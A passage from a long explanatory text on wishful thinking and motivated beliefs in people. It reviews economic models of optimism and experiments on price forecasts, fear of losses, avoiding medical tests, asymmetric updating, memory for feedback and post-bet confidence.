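In this model, a chance of zero stays zero however much someone wants the prize, because zero times anything is zero. Caplin and Leahy remark that American fans can hardly fantasise about winning the World Cup once their team is out. With the same prize and θ, a chance of 0.01 rises only to 0.03, and 0.90 rises to 0.96. The distortion is largest for a chance of about 0.38, which becomes 0.62. The model therefore predicts the most wishful thinking about prizes that are slightly less likely than not.

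For the woman with the venture to raise her estimate from 0.35 to 0.45, as in the first section, θ would have to be about 0.003, which is so small because her utilities run from −40 to 100. She would look forward to a venture worth 23 and, even after subtracting a mental cost of about 7, would prefer it to the job at 10. Someone who saw only her choice could not tell whether she overrated her chances or liked risk. Caplin and Leahy show that this holds in general in their model, so testing the model requires data on people's beliefs as well as their choices.

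They also use the formula to explain procrastination. Suppose that doing a chore today costs 1. Tomorrow it will cost 0.5 if the person is free, but if she is busy she must do it the day after at a cost of 2. If she has an even chance of being free, waiting costs 1.25 on average and she should act today. With a θ of 1, she believes she has an 82 per cent chance of being free and expects waiting to cost only 0.77. The mental cost of the distortion raises this to 0.99, which is still slightly less than the cost of acting today, so she waits.

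The exact numbers depend on the shape of the cost, which nobody has measured. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, replace the logarithm with a family of measures of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Beliefs lean towards the better outcomes under all of them, but by different amounts. With the same prize and the same weight on the cost, a cost based on squared differences raises a probability of 0.30 to about 0.41. Some members of the family even let people give an impossible outcome a positive probability if it is the best one. The rule that impossible events stay impossible therefore follows from the choice of cost function and isn't evidence about how people think.

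The value of θ is also hard to determine. Caplin and Leahy say that it must be very small for the toss of a coin that everyone knows to be fair. A very small θ would also fit the unbiased probabilities that people gave for drawing cards. But if θ can vary between situations, the model can fit almost any result unless someone specifies in advance what θ depends on.

### Bias without a purpose

The economist Guy Mayraz reached the same exponential formula from a different assumption. In his model, a person's beliefs lean towards what she wants, but she gains nothing from the error. His version of θ, the "coefficient of relative optimism", is a fixed trait of the person. It is positive for optimists, zero for realists and negative for pessimists, who overestimate the chance of bad outcomes.

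In *Twisting the truth*, Kovach (2020) derives a more general version from assumptions about how people choose. In his example, someone who prefers electric cars to petrol ones inherits shares in an oil company. She now wants to believe that governments won't tighten environmental rules, comes to think it likely, and chooses the petrol car. Her wishful thinking has led her to bet twice that the rules won't tighten, when a cautious person in her place would have had some reason to buy the electric car as insurance.

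Accuracy incentives, payments that grow as a forecast gets closer to the truth, can separate these theories. Suppose someone forecasts a price and will gain money if it is high. In another paper called *Wishful Thinking* (2011), Mayraz calculates how much each model should raise her forecast. On his own model the shift is ψκσ², where ψ is her optimism, κ is how much she gains from each unit of price, and σ² is the variance of her belief, which measures her uncertainty. On Brunnermeier and Parker's model it is wκσ²/α, where w is the weight she gives to anticipation relative to the outcome and α is the size of the accuracy bonus. Doubling the bonus should therefore halve the bias on Brunnermeier and Parker's model, where people trade pleasure against mistakes, and leave it unchanged on Mayraz's, where the bias has no purpose.

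In Caplin and Leahy's model, a bonus for a correct prediction makes a wishful person more confident in her prediction but never changes it, because she treats the bonus as one more thing to look forward to. Suppose the prize has a chance of 0.30, θ is 1, and a correct yes-or-no prediction earns a bonus M. If she predicts the prize, she receives 1 + M if it comes and nothing otherwise. If she predicts no prize, she receives 1 if it comes and M if it does not. Under the best beliefs, the net value of a prediction is the logarithm of the formula's denominator, so predicting the prize is worth ln(0.30e^(1+M) + 0.70) and predicting against it is worth ln(0.30e + 0.70e^M). The first value is larger for every M because 0.30e, or 0.82, is more than 0.70.

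### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz tested the models on 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied business, finance or economics. Each saw a series of charts of past wheat prices, adapted from real share prices, and forecast the price on day 100. Prices always lay between £4,000 and £16,000. Some students were "farmers", who would sell their crop at the day-100 price, and others were "bakers", who would have to buy wheat at that price to make bread they had already sold for a fixed sum. For each extra £1,000 in the price, most farmers gained £1 in real money and most bakers lost £1. The students also received a bonus for accuracy, which they could not increase by forecasting hopefully.

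Farmers forecast prices £452 higher than bakers, a gap of nearly 4 per cent of the possible range. This excludes 13 students who later admitted that they had sometimes reported a higher or lower number than they believed. Including them reduces the gap to £390. A cautious farmer has a reason to lower her forecast so that she gets the bonus when her crop sells badly. If farmers hedged this way, the true difference in beliefs would be larger than the measured one.

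The largest possible bonus was £1 in some sessions, £2 in others and £5 in the rest. The table compares the gaps Mayraz found with what the trade-off theory implies when the £1 sessions are the starting point.

| Largest accuracy bonus | Gap between farmers and bakers | Gap if it shrank in proportion to the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £298 | £298 |
| £2 | £569 | £149 |
| £5 | £645 | £60 |

The increase in the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.40), but a fall in proportion to the bonus does not fit the data (p = 0.014). As all the models imply, the gap was larger on the charts that students felt least sure about (£635) than on the others (£269). Halving what the students stood to gain or lose from the price roughly halved the gap, from £495 to £260, but too few students had the lower stakes to tell whether this was more than noise.

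Mayraz's evidence weakly suggests that these forecasts were more than biased guesses. The gap was £628 among students who were generally confident in their forecasts, compared with £276 among the less confident. It was also larger among those who thought that market prices can be predicted. People who were guessing for fun should show the opposite pattern.

The design has two weaknesses. Everyone in a session played the same role, and there were only 12 sessions, so a few unusual groups could have affected the result. There was also no neutral group, so we can't tell whether the farmers, the bakers, or both were too hopeful.

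### Two attempts that went differently

Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, added a neutral group and ran a modified version online with 181 people. This time bakers forecast prices $427 higher than farmers. The neutral group's forecasts were $189 below the bakers' and $238 above the farmers', so both bakers and farmers leaned towards the outcome that would hurt them. Only farmers who described themselves as willing to take risks were optimistic.

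The changes to the design may explain some of this. Participants saw a full year of prices and had to forecast only ten days ahead, which may have left less room for wishful thinking. They earned $10 if they came within $50 of the right price and nothing otherwise, instead of a bonus that rose gradually with accuracy. This makes a low forecast attractive to a nervous farmer as insurance, and it would fit the optimism of the farmers who didn't mind risk. The paper is also short, and its main table reports standard errors of zero, so readers can't judge how precise the estimates are. I still count it against Mayraz's result, because he concluded that the bias affects "any and all" judgments, and such a bias should survive a change of charts and bonus.

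In a companion experiment, Huseynov and colleagues showed cattle producers videos of bulls and asked them to predict each bull's market price in the role of buyer or seller. This time they did find optimism, which disappeared when they gave the producers breeding data on the bulls.

Coutts (2015), in *Testing Models of Belief Bias*, tested the trade-off theory against a model by Anat Bracha and Donald Brown in which, as in Caplin and Leahy's, distorting reality has a psychological cost. He asked people about events with two possible outcomes and varied both the prize for one outcome and the payment for accuracy. People were optimistic on the whole, and the bias grew when he paid more for accuracy. This is what one would expect if people treat the bonus as one more thing to look forward to. If the bonus made optimism more expensive, the bias should have shrunk. The published version, Coutts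 (2019), in *Testing models of belief bias*, keeps the same contrast between material and psychological costs. Engelmann and colleagues report that Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of his three tasks, so his evidence on what makes it grow or shrink is limited.

### Shocks, losses and blurry patterns

All of these experiments offered people something to hope for. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that fear is a stronger motive and tested this in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, a striped pattern appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial she learned which tilt would bring a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds. Her answer had no effect on the shock, but a correct one could earn her money.

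Wishful thinking here is accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. Someone who always reports the harmless tilt is right on every harmless pattern and wrong on every threatening one, and so scores 100, while always reporting the threatening tilt gives −100. Poor eyesight alone gives a score of zero, because it lowers accuracy on both kinds of pattern equally. The threatening tilt also switched between left and right, so a habit of answering "left" would not bias the score.

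| Experiment | People | Task | What was at stake | Accuracy bonus | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4 points |
| 4 | 407 | Red or blue majority of 100 dots | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8 points |
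| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.50 | £1 | 14 points |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Gain of £0.50 | £1 | −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, people identified 78.1 per cent of the harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent of the threatening ones. The size of the effect varied a great deal, and the team could not say exactly why. One possibility is that the advertisement for the first experiment mentioned shocks and so attracted people who were not much afraid of them.

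Wishful thinking explains these results better than distraction does. If threats simply distracted people, accuracy should drop below its normal level when there is something to fear, and it should drop most on easy patterns, where people can be surest that they have seen the dangerous one. Instead, the effect was largest on hard patterns. Accuracy in trials with no possible loss was also between the figures for harmless and threatening patterns, as expected if people lean towards the comforting answer. The effect did not depend on believing that reporting a harmless pattern would prevent the loss. The 81 per cent of participants who knew afterwards that their answers had no influence were about as biased as the rest.

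Biased guessing is harder to rule out, because people who have no idea which way the stripes tilted lose nothing by naming the harmless tilt. The best evidence against it comes from the first experiment, which also asked people how confident they were and paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers. Their confidence shifted about as much as their answers did. On average they put the chance that they had seen the dangerous tilt at 48.6 per cent, when the true figure was 50. This shift in reported belief is real but small, and the later experiments, where the effects were mostly larger, recorded only people's answers and not their confidence.

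Ambiguity increased the bias in all four experiments. In the shock experiment, the bias was about 2 points on the easy and medium patterns, which could be due to chance, and about 8 points on the hardest.

### When pay helps

Raising the bonus 20- to 200-fold did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments. In the second, the bias was 16.6 points with a bonus of 10 pence and 17.0 points with a bonus of £8. People noticed the larger bonus, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate because the pattern had already disappeared from the screen.

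The dots in the fourth experiment stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Here the larger bonus raised accuracy by 1.6 points. It did not reduce wishful thinking across the whole group, but its effect varied with how often people counted. About half said afterwards that they had never counted, and money did not change their bias. Among the 38 per cent who sometimes counted, the larger bonus reduced it. The 9 per cent who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed little bias whatever the bonus. People chose for themselves whether to count, so the counters may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that pay works by getting people to collect better evidence and does little to change how they treat the evidence they have.

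The money at stake was smaller than the bonuses suggest. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that the bias cost people 87 pence in the second experiment, or about ten minutes' pay, because their accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points on threatening patterns when the bonus was £8. But the same bias helped them on harmless patterns. Across both kinds, accuracy was only 2.7 points lower than in trials without losses, which is worth about 22 pence, and in the dot experiment there was almost no difference. The researchers reply that participants can't tell in advance which kind of trial they are in, so they lower their expected earnings whenever they depart from their best guess. That is correct, but the expected loss is tiny when they are nearly undecided, and the bias was strongest on the patterns that left people most unsure.

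Studies using other kinds of questions have produced mostly similar results. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered American football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions, and the fans still overrated their own team. Heather Lench and Peter Ditto found that incentives did not reduce people's optimism about unpleasant events in their own lives. However, Florian Zimmermann found that incentives reduced self-serving errors when people recalled feedback about themselves. This fits the results with the dots, since people can often remember more if they try.

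### Gains and losses

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group began with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain tilt appeared. The other began with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a certain tilt appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to finish with about £8. The group facing losses showed 14 points of wishful thinking. The group hoping for gains showed 5 points of pessimism, meaning it was better at spotting the patterns that brought no money. The group facing losses also reported more anxiety and less excitement.

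Part of the pessimism may have been hedging. Someone who reports that no gain is coming can at least collect the accuracy bonus if she is right. The effect was small and statistically insignificant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, who have less reason to hedge, and also among people who reported strong emotions. The result may explain why experiments with prizes had produced mixed evidence. Mayraz's farmers and bakers are something of an exception, since they were optimistic about profits.

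### Which model survives

The theory that people trade off the pleasure of a belief against the mistakes it causes does worst in these tests. If people were balancing the two, the bonuses were large enough to shrink the bias to a fraction of its size. They had no such effect on forecasts of prices or on quick judgments of patterns, and in Coutts's experiment the bias grew. Brunnermeier and Parker could answer that most of the sums were trivial. But their theory is about how the bias changes as the cost of mistakes changes, so a 200-fold increase from a small base should still have a visible effect.

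Mayraz was right that paying people for accuracy does not reduce the bias, and his model and Caplin and Leahy's both imply that uncertainty matters, provided that θ is larger when the evidence is weaker. Their shared formula also implies a much stronger bias when the stakes are higher, but when Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. Reported anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, so the larger loss did not feel fifty times worse, and the result is weaker evidence against the formula than it first appears. The difference between gains and losses is a more serious problem for the formula. Both groups in the fifth experiment faced the same final sums, and a single, fixed coefficient of optimism cannot make a person hopeful about a loss and gloomy about an equivalent gain.

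After seeing their results, Engelmann and colleagues proposed that people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit but not beyond it, and that clearer evidence lowers the limit. This explains why bonuses and stakes both have weak effects, and why bonuses help only when they lead people to get better evidence. Burgh and Melo (2025), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, develop a similar idea in a detailed model, where a person may multiply the probability of an outcome by anything up to a fixed maximum without penalty. If the maximum is 1.67, she believes that a wanted outcome with a 0.30 chance has a 0.50 chance, whether the prize is a pound or a house. The same maximum turns any chance of 0.60 or more into certainty, which seems too strong.

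Of these accounts, the one with a free limit fits the evidence best, but it was built to fit results that were already known, and it does not by itself explain why fear should move beliefs more than hope. The rewards for being right were also small, at most £5 for Mayraz's students and €21 in the shock experiment. The closest thing to farmers and bakers outside the laboratory is a survey of Japanese firms that Takatoshi Ito published in 1990. Exporters, who gain from a weak yen, tended to expect it to fall, and importers tended to expect it to rise. Kovach cites a study of employees who put more of their savings into their own employer's shares after a corporate spin-off and lost nearly 20 per cent of their retirement income by overinvesting. Both cases suggest that wishful thinking can survive when a lot of money is at stake. But neither study assigned people to firms at random, exporters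 and importers may read different news, and employees may buy shares out of loyalty.

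## How desire affects the search for and use of evidence

If exporters and importers read different news about the yen, each group could judge what it read fairly and still arrive at the forecast it prefers. Bar-Hillel and Budescu suspected that desire acts mainly by affecting which evidence comes to mind. Before evidence can change a belief, a person has to look for it, perceive it, accept it as reliable and decide how much it should count. Later she has to remember it. Researchers have found signs of bias at each of these steps, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

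### Avoiding the answer

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. Someone with one affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the gene, and everyone who carries it eventually falls ill. Since 1993 people have been able to find out whether they carry the gene through a blood test, for which the laboratory charges $200 to $300. There is no cure, but the result matters for decisions about children, savings and retirement.

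Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk of Huntington disease, none of whom had taken the genetic test for it when they enrolled. Over ten years, about 7 per cent took it. This is hard to explain with the expected-utility rule, which implies that free information can't make people worse off because they can always ignore it.

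At each visit, an investigator examined the participants for signs of the disease without telling them the result. Untested people with unmistakable signs put their own chance of carrying the gene at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them said there was no chance at all. Across the whole group, a rise of 10 percentage points in the real risk was associated with a rise of about 1 point in the risk people reported. Most untested people also planned as if they were healthy, retiring at the same rate as people who knew that they didn't carry the gene. People who knew that they carried it were more than twice as likely to retire.

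Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people trade the pleasure of a belief against the mistakes it causes. Let p be a woman's risk, and count a healthy future as worth 1 and illness as worth 0. If she plans for health and turns out to be ill, she loses a further Ω (omega). The weight she gives to anticipation is δ (delta). Without the test, she can believe that she is healthy, which is worth δ now and (1 − p) − pΩ later. With the test, she plans correctly but can feel only what the result justifies, which is worth (1 + δ)(1 − p) on average. The difference between the two is the value of the test, before its cost:

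p(Ω − δ)

With Ω at 0.6 and δ at 0.5, the test is worth 0.05 to someone with a risk of 0.5 and 0.08 to someone with a risk of 0.8. This fits the finding that people were most likely to take the test when their symptoms were worst or had just worsened. If δ is larger than Ω, the test has negative value, and a person will refuse it even if it is free.

The model fits the details less well. It predicts that untested people will be certain they are healthy until their risk is high, but most untested people admitted to a risk of 40 or 50 per cent. People also have other reasons to avoid the test, such as keeping the result from insurers, and many who took it paid for it themselves. Privacy would explain the low rate of testing but not people's beliefs about their risk. Some people may not have noticed slight symptoms, but Oster and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated the real risks.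 The disease can also impair thinking, but even people with mild signs were slow to revise their estimates.

### Seeing the rewarding picture

In 2006 the psychologists Emily Balcetis and David Dunning told volunteers that a computer would assign them either orange juice or a foul-smelling health drink by showing them a letter or a number. It then briefly displayed a figure that could be read as either a B or a 13. People tended to report whichever reading would get them the juice.

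Balcetis and Dunning also used measures that are harder to fake, because volunteers who noticed both readings could have reported only the one they wanted. They tracked eye movements and tested how quickly people recognised words related to each reading. The results suggested that people had been aware of only one reading, usually the one they wanted.

Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues (2019) tried to separate what people see from what they are inclined to answer. Participants in a brain scanner looked at photographs that blended a face with a scene and judged which made up more of the image. They earned money for correct answers, and on each trial they could also win or lose money depending on which category was larger, whatever they answered. Their answers were biased towards the category that would win them money. Leong's team analysed the answers with a standard model in which people gather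 evidence over time until they have enough for one answer. In this model, desire can give one answer a head start, which amounts to biased guessing, or it can make evidence for that answer build up faster. The team found both effects, and the faster build-up was associated with stronger activity in brain areas that respond to the wanted category.

Windschitl and his team tested the idea that desire makes evidence seem stronger, using cards and trivia, and rejected it. Their result is compatible with motivated seeing, because a blurred face can be seen in more than one way and a figure such as "four cards in ten" cannot. Engelmann and colleagues likewise found the most wishful thinking on the patterns that were hardest to make out. Most evidence about licences, elections and share prices comes in words and figures, so motivated seeing probably accounts for little of the bias in such forecasts.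 It matters more for a referee or a doctor reading a scan.

### Doubting bad news

People can still question evidence after they have seen it. In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told students that a strip of paper would react with their saliva and show whether they were prone to disorders of the pancreas. The enzyme it was supposed to detect did not exist, and the strip was ordinary yellow paper that never changed colour. Half of the students believed an unchanged strip meant good health, and the other half believed it meant they were prone to the disorders.

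Students with the good result mostly dipped the strip once and waited for the experimenter. The others took longer to accept that the test was finished. They put the strip directly on their tongues, shook it, blew on it and dipped it again "up to 12 times", according to the original report as quoted in Everyday Psych's *Facts*. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more things out of the ordinary in their recent lives that could have affected the result.

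People who recheck only unwelcome results can be misled even when each check is fair. Suppose that a test wrongly reassures a sick person one time in ten, and that the results of repeated tests are independent. If she tests once, her chance of false reassurance is 10 per cent. If she keeps testing until she gets the answer she wants, up to 12 tests in all, it is 72 per cent (1 − 0.9¹²).

Ditto and Lopez found the same unequal effort when people judged someone else. Participants turned over cards with information about a student to decide whether he was intelligent, and they needed fewer cards to conclude that a disagreeable student was stupid than that he was clever. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, says people who disliked the student "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day".

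However, a student with no symptoms has good reason to doubt an alarming result more than a reassuring one. If one student in 20 has the disorder and the test is right nine times in ten, an alarming result is correct only about a third of the time, while a reassuring one is correct more than 99 per cent of the time. So even an unbiased student would want to retest after an alarming result.

A design by the economist Michael Thaler, described in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), avoids this problem. People guessed the answer to a politically charged question or estimated their own performance, then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong. Because people had guessed the value they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below, they should have found both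 messages equally believable. Yet they put too much trust in messages that favoured their party or their own performance. This is the clearest evidence that people doubt unwelcome news because it is unwelcome and not only because it is surprising.

### How far a signal should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The strength of a piece of evidence is the number of times likelier it would be if the belief were true than if it were false. To update, a person multiplies:

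new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a man thinks he is as likely as not to have scored in the top half on a test, so his odds of being in the top half are 1. He then hears something that is three times as likely if he is in the top half. His odds rise to 3, a probability of 0.75. Next he hears something that is three times as likely if he is in the bottom half. He divides by 3 and is back at odds of 1, a probability of 0.50. The order of the two signals makes no difference.

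On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition. The good signal adds 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and the bad one subtracts 1.10. Someone who gives bad news half its proper weight subtracts only 0.55 and so ends at 0.55, which corresponds to odds of 1.73 and a probability of about 0.63. Psychologists and economists call this asymmetric updating. The error grows with more evidence. After five such pairs of signals, the fair reasoner still assigns a probability of 0.50, while the asymmetric one assigns 0.94.

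People can also revise their beliefs too little without being biased towards what they want. Someone who starts at 0.50 and gives equally strong good and bad news half the weight it deserves returns to 0.50, although he is too cautious after the first piece of news. To diagnose wishful thinking, experimenters therefore have to compare people's response to bad news with their response to equally strong good news, because reluctance to accept bad news may only reflect general caution.

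### The dispute over life risks

Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan (2011) reported the best-known evidence of asymmetric updating. They asked people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, they showed the average risk for similar people, and later they asked for a second estimate. People revised their estimates more when the average was lower than their own estimate (good news) than when it was higher (bad news).

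Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that unbiased people could produce this pattern. The earlier researchers had told participants the average risk, but a person's own risk may reasonably differ from it. A woman who has never smoked, for example, should expect a lower than average risk of lung disease. The news is good for her if the average is lower than she had assumed, even if it is higher than her own risk.

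For example, suppose three women each have a healthy history that makes their odds of an illness 0.375 times the average odds. They start with different estimates of the average risk, and all learn that it is 30 per cent. Each updates perfectly and concludes that her own risk is 14 per cent.

| Her idea of the average | Her own risk, before | After learning that the average is 30% | What the news really was | How Sharot's method counts it |
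|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 14% (down 22 points) | Good | Good |
| 40% | 20% | 14% (down 6 points) | Good | Bad |
| 20% | 9% | 14% (up 5 points) | Bad | Bad |

By this method, people revised their estimates by 22 points after good news. The two "bad news" revisions go in opposite directions and almost cancel out, so people seem to have ignored bad news. Most of the error comes from the middle row, where the woman correctly lowered her estimate after what the method counts as bad news. Sorting the news correctly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The second and third women were both wrong about the average by 10 points, but the one who got good news had to revise her own risk slightly more (6.2 points against 5.3), because equal changes in the average do not produce equal changes in a risk close to zero.

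Shah and colleagues then ran five experiments and analysed the results in several ways, including by comparing participants' updating with Bayes' rule. They found no optimistic updating. But they conceded that every available method of analysis had serious weaknesses, so their result doesn't prove that people treat good and bad news equally.

Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 by applying their critics' methods, including the comparison with Bayes' rule, to their own data. They reported that the bias remained. Shah's team had also asked about pleasant events, where a higher figure is good news. Garrett and Sharot said that these experiments were flawed, and that people favoured good news about pleasant events too once the flaws were corrected.

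A later study by Jason Burton and colleagues (2022) weakens this reply. In three preregistered experiments with 300 people, they used the same procedure for events that were neither good nor bad and still found lopsided revisions, which optimism can't explain. The results also varied across samples and methods of analysis. People may still favour good news about their health, but this procedure can't establish it.

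### News about oneself and news about money

Experimenters can avoid these difficulties by giving people signals of known strength, so that Bayes' rule determines how much their beliefs should change. Economists have often done this with intelligence tests. Participants take the test, estimate the chance that they ranked in the top half, receive partly random feedback and then estimate again.

Experiments conflict on whether people give more weight to good feedback than to bad. David Eil and Justin Rao, and separately Markus Möbius and colleagues, found that they do. Seda Ertac and Alexander Coutts did not, and Qiao's review lists experiments in which people responded more strongly to bad news. Kozakiewicz found a large difference in favour of good news. She compared people who received real feedback with a control group who took the same test and considered the same signals hypothetically,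 which helps separate the effect of wanting from ordinary errors in handling probabilities.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in when people expect to learn the truth. Christoph Drobner found optimistic updating among people who did not expect to learn their real result soon, but not among people who knew they would learn it at once. This agrees with Krizan and Windschitl's suggestion that people restrain their optimism when events are about to show whether they were right. But even a short delay seems to weaken this restraint. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy told people their true rank four weeks after the feedback, and people did update asymmetrically.

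Most of the asymmetry disappears when money is at stake instead of self-esteem. Kai Barron (2021) gave people a financial interest in one of two possible states of the world and showed them signals of known strength. On average they updated close to Bayes' rule and did not give significantly more weight to good news. Individuals differed a great deal, but Barron found no sizeable group who favoured good news.

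In *Can wishful thinking explain evidence for overconfidence?*, Gneezy, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) found a similar result with breakfast cereal. They filled one box with ten light pieces, another with nine light and one dark, and a third with four light and six dark. Participants saw a piece drawn at random from a randomly chosen box and judged which box it came from. A light piece should raise the probability of the best box, the all-light one, from 0.33 to 0.43. On average, participants changed their estimates less than they should have. Only the most optimistic showed a hint of wishful thinking, as fewer of those confident of having the best box had it than their confidence implied.

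Mayraz's farmers and bakers also had only money at stake, and they were biased. The difference may be that they had to interpret a price chart, which can support several forecasts, whereas Barron's participants knew exactly how strong each signal was. The comparison is loose, because the experiments differed in many other ways, but it fits the results with the cards, the blended photographs and the blurry patterns, which suggest that desire has little influence when the meaning of the evidence is fixed.

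### One signal, two explanations

Outside the laboratory, evidence can usually be interpreted in more than one way. Plaintiffs and defendants who read the same case file can each find a story in it that favours them. Qiao's experiment shows how a slight preference can have a large effect on belief when evidence is ambiguous.

Participants saw two carts, each carrying an urn X and an urn Y filled with purple and orange balls. The computer picked X or Y at random and, separately, one of the carts. It then drew a ball from the chosen urn and showed participants only its colour. In one version, 70 per cent of the balls in cart A's urn X were purple, compared with 25 per cent in its urn Y. In cart B, 35 per cent were purple in urn X and 85 per cent in urn Y. A purple ball was therefore evidence for urn X if it came from cart A, but for urn Y if it came from cart B.

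The correct method is to weight both carts by how likely each is to produce a purple ball, which gives a probability of 0.49 for urn X. But some people consider only cart B, because it is more likely to produce a purple ball (60 per cent against 47.5 per cent), and conclude that the probability of X is only 0.29.

Now suppose that such a person wants the answer to be X, and that this makes any colour seem t times likelier to have come from an X urn. At t = 1, she has no bias. As t rises, purple seems to fit cart A better, and she switches from cart B to cart A once 0.70t + 0.25 exceeds 0.35t + 0.85, at a t of about 1.71. Her probability for X then jumps from 0.41 to 0.83. Someone with the same bias who averages over both carts moves smoothly from 0.49 to 0.62 as t rises from 1 to 1.71. If the ball is orange, the first person's bias makes her switch carts in the opposite direction and again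 conclude that X is very likely, so above this threshold she takes either colour as evidence for X.

Qiao tested this on 193 students. Urn X paid them about 13 cents more than urn Y in one part of the experiment and the same amount in the other. Based on their answers when the urns paid the same, Qiao classified 132 students as averaging over the carts, 33 as picking the best-fitting one and 28 as ignoring the ball. The extra money raised the averagers' belief in X by 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance, and the pickers' belief by 8.4 points. Seven students had answered very much like pickers on the version above, and when X paid more, six of them moved close to the answer implied by the other cart.

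The number of pickers depends on how Qiao models their errors. A looser method counts 63 and puts the effect at 4.9 points. Qiao also predicted that the money would matter more when the two carts explained the ball almost equally well. The data leaned that way, but not significantly. He recorded only beliefs, so he could not observe people changing carts. Even without money on X, the pickers' answers were further from 50 per cent than the averagers' (29 points against 16). Their extreme beliefs come largely from settling on a single explanation, and even a small preference can determine which one.

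### Forgetting bad news

A person may accept bad news when she hears it and later forget it. Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave students an intelligence test, put each of them in a group of ten and asked how likely they were to be in the top half. Each student then learned whether she had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members of her group. Because the three were chosen at random, students with the same rank could receive different news, so any later difference between them came from the news, not their ability.

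In Zimmermann's study, students who got good news raised their estimates by about 11 points, and those who got bad news lowered theirs by about 14. After accounting for how far Bayes' rule would have moved them, Zimmermann found only weak evidence that they favoured good news. Among other students, asked a month after the feedback, the effect of good news was still 11 points, but the effect of bad news had shrunk to about 4. Students who received no feedback did not become more confident over the month, so confidence does not simply recover with time.

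In a further experiment, Zimmermann asked students after a month how many of the three comparisons had come out in their favour and paid €2 for a correct answer. Of those with good news, 91 per cent answered correctly, compared with 50 per cent of those with bad news. A quarter of the second group said they didn't recall, although this answer earned nothing and a guess might have earned €2. Those who misremembered mostly recalled better news than they had received. Twenty minutes after the feedback, all but one had remembered it correctly.

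Students had not entirely forgotten the bad news, since they recalled it better when Zimmermann paid them much more. Their beliefs also reflected the bad news more fully when he told them in advance that they would have to estimate their rank again in a month. But desire may not explain all of the forgetting. Most students had rated themselves above the middle from the start, and people may find it easier to remember news that agrees with what they already think.

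Zimmermann's result may also explain why experiments on asymmetric updating disagree. In most of them, participants give their new estimates within minutes, when students in his experiment showed almost no bias.

### Surer after the bet

People can also become more confident in a belief without new evidence. In 1968 Robert Knox and James Inkster asked 141 people at a Canadian racetrack to rate their horse's chances on a scale from 1 to 7. Of these, 69 were about to place a $2 bet and 72 had placed one a few seconds earlier. The median rating was 3.48 before the bet and 4.81 after it.

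Knox and Inkster attributed bettors' greater confidence after placing a bet to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash with each other or with one's actions. A man who has just bought a ticket can't change horses, so his earlier doubts clash with what he has done, and he can relieve the discomfort by becoming more confident in his horse. Wishful thinking predicts a similar change, since a bettor has more reason to want his horse to win once he has bet on it. The study's results fit both explanations.

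Knox and Inkster questioned different people before and after the bet, so some of the gap in confidence could come from doubters who left the queue without betting. Bettors may also have compared the horses one last time at the window. The second explanation is weaker for games of pure chance, where there is nothing to compare. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, questioned visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition just before or just after they paid to play such games, and found the same rise in confidence.

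## Sour grapes: how a goal loses value when it seems out of reach

The bettors at the racetrack adjusted a belief to fit a fixed situation, becoming more confident in their horses once they could no longer change their bets. People may also adjust their desires in this way. In sour grapes, they want something less because they can't have it, or probably can't.

The process has four stages. Suppose the woman with the venture values success at 100 and gives herself a 0.40 chance of it. She then hears that the licensing office has turned down several similar firms, and she lowers the chance to 0.20. She is now more likely to be disappointed. She begins to say that running the business would have been a headache, and she values success at only 75. Thinking about the licence then hurts less.

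She was right to lower her estimate of the chance of success, and that alone is enough to make her take the job, because the venture is now worth 20 − 32 = −12 to her. Sour grapes comes later, when she also lowers the value she places on success, even though the news about the licensing office was no evidence about what success would be like.

### Failing a practice test

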